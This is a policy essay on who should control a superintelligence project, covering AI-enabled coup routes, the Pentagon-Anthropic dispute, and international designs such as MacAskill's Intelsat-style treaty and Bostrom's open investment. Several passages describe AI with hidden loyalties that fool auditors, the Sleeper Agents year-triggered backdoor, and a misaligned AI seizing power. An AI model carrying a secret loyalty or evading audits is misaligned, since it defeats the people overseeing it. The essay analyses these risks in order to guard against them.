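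A president, an agency or a small group could take over the project through steps that look like ordinary influence. Governments often dismiss directors, move offices and classify reports. These changes are a warning sign when each one leaves fewer people able to undo the next.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The AI they consider is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, which was far beyond any system at the time. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, but they make no claim about how many would try.

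One way to seize power is to replace the people who might refuse an illegal order with AI. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow or reluctant to use force. Legislators got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Armed robots that obeyed only the president might have kept the legislators out. Davidson and colleagues call such systems "singularly loyal". They worry most about armies, but loyal AI in government offices could also run surveillance and censorship. If machines did the work, strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace even his own supporters.

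An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law or its users while working for someone else. A project's leader could tell the AI systems that do the research to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy one. Some evidence suggests that such behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code if its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses if they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. But the researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often an auditor would find a hidden loyalty.

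The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much work such systems could do:

- By 2030 the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company would use about 40 per cent of that capacity, which gives roughly 10²³ operations a second in total.
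- Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- If AI did as much with each operation as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

Even the lowest figure is close to the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. The copies would not be soldiers, but they could design weapons, look for gaps in the constitution, write propaganda or hack into the army's existing robots. A plotter might need to control only a small part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene.

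### How a president could take over a state project

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, distinguishes coups that subvert an existing army from private groups that build their own, and from elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them. An elected leader is the most obvious threat to a state project, because the project already answers to him. Suppose the United States had merged its leading laboratories into one project whose director reported to the president. He might take it over like this:

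| Step | Who could stop it | How they might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The president puts loyal people in charge of the project and its security | Senators, if the posts require their consent | He appoints acting officials, or his party has a majority and goes along |
| The new managers limit the strongest model to a handful of officials, citing foreign spies | Congressional committees, and staff who lose their access | The committees do not hear about it, or they believe the reason given |
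| A small team retrains the model to obey the president even when he breaks the law | Engineers who refuse or report it, and outside auditors | AI does the engineering, and the auditors receive a different copy |
| The armed forces and police put the model into drones, surveillance and command systems | Congress, senior officers, and rival projects whose models could test it | A crisis hurries the purchase, and the merger has left no rivals |
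| The president ignores an election result or a court order | Judges, soldiers, officials and crowds | Machines now do the work that people could have refused to do |

The early steps of a takeover are the easiest to reverse but the hardest to recognise. Restricting a model to a few officials could be good security, and Aschenbrenner recommended strict limits on access for that reason. Legislators may not press for details, as Truman's Senate committee did not during the Manhattan Project. By the last step the takeover would be obvious, but the people who could have prevented it earlier might no longer be able to.

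Courts have stopped a president from taking over private industry before. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without Congress's approval, and he gave them back. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that AI is different because steel did not potentially threaten the existence of the state. A president who wanted the AI laboratories could make the same argument, and no court has yet had to judge it. The 1952 ruling also worked because Truman obeyed it, since a judge cannot enforce an order against an army that ignores it.

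Several checks may also give less protection than they seem to. If each of the last four steps in the table has an even and independent chance of being stopped, the plot gets past all four one time in 16, or about 6 per cent. But if the committees, auditors, officers and judges all rely on what the project's managers tell them, a lie that fools one will probably fool the others, and the plot's chance of success rises towards 50 per cent. Rival projects help because their engineers can examine a model without trusting the managers who built it.

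A director who controlled training, or an intelligence agency that guarded the models, could also carry out some of these steps without the president's knowledge. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that if people blindly trust the language of national security, frontier AI could end up with the intelligence services or with "capricious political appointees". A president can dismiss an agency's head, so the agency would need secrecy more than the president would, and a hidden loyalty would suit it better than an open order.

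Plotters would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a leader who used AI to seize power could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, he might be helping it take power for itself. This risk might deter a leader who understood it, but it might not deter one who thought his engineers had solved alignment. If he had dismissed the engineers who disagreed, he would hear little to change his mind.

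### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No superintelligence project exists yet for anyone to seize, but in 2026 the American government put heavy pressure on a developer to remove limits on its AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the military use Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use".

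In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could force a company to drop its restrictions or retrain a model. An order to retrain Claude would have moved the government from buying AI to directing its development.

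Hegseth chose the label, and on 27 February he and Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. He issued the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a label, which is usually associated with foreign adversaries (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). In September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

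The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Gibbons's statement that courts found the label unlawful therefore describes only one court's decision.

- **California, 27 August.** The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside because Anthropic had enforced its restrictions in good faith. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.
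- **Washington, 25 September.** The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. By two votes to one, the appeals court held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. It also found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute and not because of Anthropic's public statements about safety.

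Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction the government disliked. According to National Law Review, the ruling might even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three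 major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Washington ruling leaves the Pentagon free to keep Claude out.

Other parts of the government can still use Anthropic's models. At the start of December, the company gave approved security teams in the American public sector access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which finds weaknesses in software, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

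### Who should decide what the military may do?

The Pentagon has a good argument. Voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also needs to know that a system will work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material that described violence. The Pentagon said that Anthropic's openly stated limits left officers unsure whether Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. It did not accuse the company of secret sabotage. People who fear that AI companies will become too powerful should take this argument seriously, because a company that can veto the government's use of AI already has some of that power.

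But the Pentagon could have switched suppliers without restricting how its other contractors used Claude. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former security officials who had served under presidents of both parties told the appeals court that the decision was made before the reasons for it. They warned that this and later administrations could punish "any company that falls out of favor", and that developers could not keep their safety promises if the Pentagon could apply the label over any safeguard it disliked.

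"All lawful use" also allows a great deal. American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine those data into detailed records of millions of people. The executive branch is usually the first to judge whether its own plans are legal. If it can have one limit on a model removed on demand, it might next demand the removal of the limit that stops officials from using the model against their opponents.

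OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from one supplier that sound much like those it punished another supplier for. The exact terms may differ in important ways, but the contrast suggests that the dispute was partly about who makes the final decision when a contract is unclear.

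The dispute was about use policy, and nobody had lost control of Claude. The Pentagon's actions were influence, well short of seizure, because it did not take the model's weights or tell Anthropic what to train. Anthropic also survived the dispute comfortably, and the Washington court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above 900 billion dollars since the exclusion. A safety team inside a state project would not have a private company's independence from the government.

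### AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars proposed a different safeguard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They fear "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever doing so served the person they worked for. They want AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, to obey orders only within the law and to refuse any that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. The law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as people. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but today's models can read and interpret laws written in ordinary language.

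Davidson and colleagues also want AI to follow the law. They would add a rule that AI systems doing research should refuse to help anyone get around security or build a secret loyalty into an AI.

Law-following AI would in principle satisfy the Pentagon's demand, since it would do everything lawful. But officers might have the same complaint about it as they had about Claude, because a model that checks whether an order is legal may refuse one that the Pentagon's lawyers have approved. The Washington court's reasoning might even apply to law-following AI, because training a model to refuse illegal orders also changes what the model will do.

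The proposal would help most against a leader who needed the AI to commit an obvious crime, such as arresting legislators, and less against one who could first get the law changed. After the German parliament passed the Enabling Act in March 1933, Hitler's cabinet could make laws on its own, and an AI that followed German law would have had fewer grounds to resist him. The proposal's greatest weakness is that anyone who controls the weights may be able to remove the rule by retraining the model. The retraining step in the table therefore deserves the most protection, because a plotter who cannot change the model secretly has to get illegal orders past a system that will refuse them.

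### Why a good leader is not enough

A rule inside the AI would therefore still depend on people outside it who could protect the rule. The political theorist Daniel Deudney offers a way to think about this in *Bounding Power* (2007), which revives an older republican tradition. In that tradition, people are in danger both when nobody can restrain their neighbours and when nobody can restrain their ruler. Many theories of security instead treat a strong state as the remedy for violence. The American constitution of 1787 was meant to deal with both dangers. It joined the states in a union so that they would not fight one another, and divided the union's government so that no part could rule alone.

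The argument for a state project focuses on the danger from reckless companies and hostile countries. A single project under one president could reduce that danger while making it easier for the president or a small group to seize power. On Deudney's account, a country would have to guard against both dangers at once, and neglecting either would become riskier as the technology became more powerful.

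Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* recalls that the historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, credited Rome's stability less to the virtue of the Romans than to a structure in which the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others. Such a division of power works only while the bodies have comparable means, and a congressional committee with twenty staff could not follow what a million AI agents were doing. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that an executive powered by superintelligence would become too strong to control if a country improved its laws but not its oversight and enforcement.

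Putting a trustworthy person in charge might not be enough. Opponents of a single AI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts even people who mean to use it well. A superintelligence could also corrupt the person who controlled it. Most people behave decently partly because they need other people's help and have to listen to their criticism, but someone with a superintelligence might need nobody and could stop listening. The post would also attract people who wanted that power, and they would try harder than others to get it. Even if the person in charge were kind, everyone else would depend on them staying kind.

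Some leaders give up power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command of the army in 1783, though he might have used it to rule. But he would have needed thousands of officers and soldiers to go along with him, so we can't learn much from his example about a leader who would need none. Katzke and Futerman fear that winning the race could end American democracy, and this could happen even under a well-meaning president. Such a president might sincerely believe that his opponents would misuse the AI, and delay an election until the danger had passed.

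### Would a chief executive be any safer?

Supporters of a state project reply that private control would be worse. A president has a fixed term and must deal with Congress, the courts and a free press, while a chief executive who controls his board may have nobody inside the company to restrain him. OpenAI's founders were already arguing about this in 2017, when Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that one proposed structure would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, complains that a few private firms, without asking citizens, are already writing the rules of a system that will govern American life.

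This reply is right about what happens inside a company, but it underrates the constraints from outside. As Forethought observed, a government can restrain a company in ways that would not work on the government's own project.

A president plotting to seize power already commands an army, so he needs AI mainly to make it obey illegal orders. A company's chief executive would have to build an army, hack one, or sell the government an AI secretly loyal to him. His staff might find it hard to stop him, but the state could until his AI was strong enough to resist it. If the AI became that strong without anyone noticing, he could be at least as dangerous as a president, with even less claim to rule.

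The comparison therefore supports close supervision of AI companies more than merging them. Supervisors can come from several parts of government, and they don't have to control the AI they inspect. Merging the companies under the president would remove their chief executives as possible dictators, but it would give their systems to someone who already commands the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single project unless a country needs one to reduce other risks. If a country does need one, they want it to coup-proof its plans before the work begins.

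## Could a joint international project avoid control by one country?

If several countries ran the project together, a president who wanted to take it over would have to deceive or defeat foreign governments as well as his own legislature. Their officials would not depend on him for their jobs, and each government would fear what he might do with the AI. Governments have tried to share powerful or expensive technology before, beginning with the atomic bomb.

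### Britain's share of the bomb

In October 1941 Roosevelt offered to coordinate American and British atomic research, or even run it jointly. British officials thought they were ahead and replied coolly. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, and in January 1943 the United States cut off most of the information it had been sharing. Churchill spent months trying to restore the exchange. On 19 August 1943, he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which set these terms:

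- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would pass information about it to anyone else without the other's consent;
- the American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could take from atomic energy after the war.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the wartime partnership to build the atomic bomb, and about two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos. On 4 July 1945 Britain formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. It had a nominal veto, but the factories, bombs and aircraft were American, so a refusal might not have stopped the attack.

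In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it. Few Americans knew about this promise or the earlier Quebec Agreement, and after Roosevelt's death his officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whose secrecy rules shut Britain out. Senator Brien McMahon, its sponsor, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

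Britain decided in 1947 to build its own bomb, gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested a bomb in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington. A public treaty ratified by the Senate would have been harder to forget than two private deals. But Britain regained access largely because it again had something to offer. A country that closed its own AI laboratories to join a shared project might have nothing to bargain with if its partner shut it out.

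### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The idea came from a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which thought inspectors would struggle to tell whether a national plant was making fuel or bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

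Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto, because most UN members sided with the United States. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

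Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, since he had ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. Neither side wanted to disarm first and trust the other to follow. If a country leading in AI asked its rivals to stop training large models immediately in return for a share of control later, they could raise the same objection.

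### Intelsat, CERN and ITER

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. When it began in 1964, the United States held 61 per cent of the votes through Comsat, a company set up under an act of Congress. Later members could together take up to 17 per cent, reducing existing members' shares in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 per cent. Comsat also managed the network and could block any decision, but the most important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

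These terms were temporary, and the founders had agreed to renegotiate them. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, each country's share depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. Intelsat got its own director general and an assembly in which every country had one vote. The American share fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s.

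The United States could give up its majority in Intelsat because it gained customers. An international telephone call needs someone at the other end, so the network became more valuable as more countries joined. The owner of a superintelligence might not need anyone else. The United States also kept control of the rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites, the United States would launch them only as experiments that did not compete with Intelsat. Europe built the Ariane rocket partly for that reason.

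CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its council, though richer members pay more. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Switzerland and France host its largest machine, but neither could gain power over the other members by seizing it, because it would get only a 27-kilometre tunnel and physics research that is already public. An AGI project would produce a system that a host country could seize to gain such power.

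ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how sharing the work can slow a project. The European Union pays about 45 per cent of the cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 per cent each. Most of them contribute mainly by making parts, because they want their own industries to learn how. For example, Europe and South Korea divided up the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel. In 2022 ITER announced that it had to repair sections whose edges did not fit together well enough to weld as planned. In 2006 the members expected the reactor to start in 2016, but the plan published in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034. The pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind also caused some of the delay.

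A slow AI project might be good for safety if nobody else were working faster. But if each member insisted on learning the whole technology, the project would also train several national teams to build a superintelligence on their own.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill used Intelsat as the model for Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. He wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it. It would work like this:

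- The founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, may join later.
- Members may not use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model unless the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much AI research. With the 16-bit arithmetic that is usual in training, a run of that size would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips nearly ten months at 40 per cent of their capacity.
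- The project hires one or more companies to build AGI, but owns the resulting models itself.
- Half of its computing power is in the United States, and the rest is in other founding countries. Every founder has access to kill switches that can shut down the data centres.
- Countries that stay outside but follow the rules get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade.

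The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting limits on the document that describes how the AI should behave. MacAskill wants those limits to forbid the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

The treaty's list of major decisions does not mention starting or pausing a training run. A safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes would cover some of these cases. Where the policy was unclear, though, the United States could continue a run even if every other member objected.

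The draft treaty may also give the United States more power than MacAskill intends. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a condition that would prevent this, which is that six of the nine founders must also agree, but the draft treaty omits it.

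He prefers a group of democracies partly because its members would demand checks on one another and the typical democratic leader is unlikely to want a dictatorship. The second reason holds only if the typical leader has the deciding vote, but this plan gives that vote to the American president on ordinary decisions.

The large American share is meant to persuade the United States to join. MacAskill thinks the country would also gain from shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or to build a rival project as Europe built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He argues that these threats would not have to be very credible, because the partners would be asking for so little. However, smaller demands would also give the partners less protection.

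MacAskill calls his support for the plan tentative and has become more hesitant since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven only by better software would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for commercial reasons.

### A global monopoly

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more demanding proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such work elsewhere. It would focus on safety, operate under very high security and share the benefits among the signatory countries. Companies could still build AI for particular tasks.

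MAGIC has the same advantage as Baruch's atomic authority. If nobody else may carry out a huge training run, inspectors only have to detect such a run, not judge whether it is safe. The proposal leaves open how to persuade states to accept the moratorium and what laws would enforce it. The Baruch Plan failed on those questions even though only one country had the bomb in 1946. Several countries now have capable AI companies, and each country would have to give up something valuable before it knew whether the consortium would treat it fairly.

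### Bostrom's plan to spread ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes leaving the work to companies and spreading their ownership around the world. In one version, a single American company sells shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of about 20 per cent for any one country. The United States regulates the company and can stop it from developing or releasing a dangerous model, but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. In another version there are several such companies, as there are now.

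Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful people who own shares will defend the company against seizure, because their own money is at stake. A Chinese investor would also have a little less reason to want a Chinese project to win. He compares his plan with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Why Bostrom prefers open investment | What he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A national project excludes 95.8% of the world's people, needs huge public funding and puts power in the hands of the security services | The host government might still restrict foreigners' access to a company's best AI |
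| CERN | Staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make spying hard to prevent, and the project might be too slow | It could be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers |
| Intelsat | A treaty takes longer to arrange, governments have to pay, and private investors have no stake to defend | It might seem more legitimate, and could spare other countries American taxes on their profits |

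He also compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to almost 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for an American state project, even if every American had an equal say. The comparison equates profit with influence, although an American with no savings can vote for the government that runs a state project but not at a shareholders' meeting.

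Selling shares widely also does not necessarily spread control. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, though he stresses that the numbers are illustrative. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one vote each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but founders might not agree.

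His main advantage is speed. AI companies already exist, many of their suppliers are publicly traded, and property law is older and better tested than any AGI treaty. But investors would mostly be defending their money. A president could secretly have the company's AI retrained to obey him without reducing dividends, so shareholders might not notice, and some might not object if they did.

### How much power does a vote give?

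A country's share of the votes can be very different from its power over decisions. Suppose a project has one large member with 52 votes and three small members with 16 each. If decisions need a simple majority, the large member decides every vote, and the small members' 48 votes have no effect.

The Banzhaf index measures such differences. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to show that some local governments had given towns votes that could never affect a result. The calculation starts with every group of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

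At a two-thirds threshold, the large member needs at least one partner, which brings the total to 68 votes. There are seven winning groups: three with one partner, three with two, and one with all three. The large member is critical in all seven. Each small member is critical only when it is the sole partner, which happens once. The large member therefore has 7 ÷ (7 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 70 per cent of the power. It also has a veto, since the others have only 48 votes between them.

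At 80 per cent the large member needs two partners. It is critical in all four winning groups, and each of the three small members is critical in two, so the large member's share falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 40 per cent.

| Votes needed | Winning groups, out of 16 possible | Large member's power | Each small member's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 7 | 70% | 10% |
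| 80 | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| More than 84 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

A higher threshold makes power more equal, but also makes it harder to decide anything. The effect on safety depends on what happens when a vote fails. With a threshold of 80 votes, any two small members, or the large one alone, can block a decision. They can stop training if the project needs 80 votes to continue, but they can keep it running if the project needs 80 votes to pause.

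The index treats every combination of members as equally likely. But a small country that relied on the large one for its defence might nearly always vote with it, which would give the large member more power than the table shows.

### When the host ignores the vote

Votes also do not bind a country that has the data centres, chips and weights on its territory and is willing to break the treaty. If its soldiers take over a data centre, it will control the machines however the other members vote.

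MacAskill's plan tries to prevent control by one country by encrypting the weights and giving each founding country part of what is needed to unlock them. One way to divide the key is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country knows one other point on the line. No country can work out the key alone, because a line through its point could cross the axis anywhere. Any two countries can draw the line and find the key. A curve with more bends can require three countries, or six. This protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to unlock the model to run it, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy the model or keep it running.

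Kill switches might help more. In Bostrom's version, several governments send regular coded messages to the data centres, which stop if too few arrive. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut down the project by withholding their messages. The host could try to alter the machines to run without the messages, but that would take time and skilled engineers, and the other governments might notice. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept kill switches controlled by its partners. He suggests instead that each founding country own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

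Keeping half of the computing power outside the United States would also make a takeover less rewarding. If the project's American half broke away, the other members would have about as many chips. But those chips would be spread among several governments, which would have to agree on what to do next, and the company that knew how to build the models might well be American.

The partners could also stop selling chipmaking equipment to the United States. The Netherlands would have particular influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. An embargo would reduce the supply of new chips, but installed chips would keep working for years, and an intelligence explosion might take only months.

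The United States has recently shown how quickly it can change other countries' access to AI chips. On 16 November 2026, it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect three days later and requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Although the rule may be a sensible precaution against China, a member of a joint project would have to consider how a partner that controlled the chips might use that power during a dispute.

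### Japan pays into an American project

Japan's role in the Genesis Mission, the American programme to use AI for scientific research, is an example of a junior partnership. In June 2026 CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site citing the news agency UPI, reported that Japan would pay $500 million of a $1 billion budget. Japan is the mission's first international partner and will also contribute expertise in quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology. In return it expects access to American technology and large amounts of data.

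If the figures are right, Japan is paying half the cost of a programme that the American Energy Secretary leads. The report mentions no voting rights for Japan. This arrangement may be a good bargain for scientific research, since Japan can use what it learns even if the partnership ends. But in a project to build superintelligence, paying half the cost without a vote or a copy of the weights would leave Japan relying on American goodwill.

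### The United States and China begin to talk

China and the United States have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, not to build it together. They held their first dialogue under the current arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Later that month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official texts. The main difference between them is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

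Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Even rivals could benefit from this, because better tests for dangerous behaviour may make models safer without making them more capable. A channel for communicating about incidents could also help if a runaway AI agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack.

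EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an escaped model if doing so would reveal how advanced its AI was.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations the agreement covers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As Bessent described it, the agreement would be satisfied by an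 officer approving a machine's recommendation every few seconds.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration. The new channel also depends on the general state of relations. Bessent leads it for the United States, and his department helped direct and write the November chip rule that China opposes, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

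Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Further talks could build some of the trust that Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint requires, but a joint project would need much more. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi want regulations on AI, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". If he means that, he is unlikely to give foreign governments 48 per cent of the votes in a superintelligence project, or switches to turn it off.

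## Which rules and institutions could protect the safety goals?

If foreign governments can neither vote on an American project's decisions nor switch it off, its safety goals depend on American rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed a set of such rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She assumed that the US government had already merged AGI development into one project, and took no position on whether it should. She wanted the project to keep measuring how hard alignment is, and to stay ready to abandon a fast route to AGI if alignment proved too hard.

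Her design has seven features:

- rules on what technical staff must report, with protected ways to dissent;
- emergency procedures that let anyone from a junior engineer to the president stop a training run;
- a civilian board of technical experts that must approve each major step;
- an internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe;
- a programme to develop ways of verifying an international agreement on AI;
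- a division that tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises;
- a plan for using AI to do AI research, with limits on its authority.

### What staff would have to report

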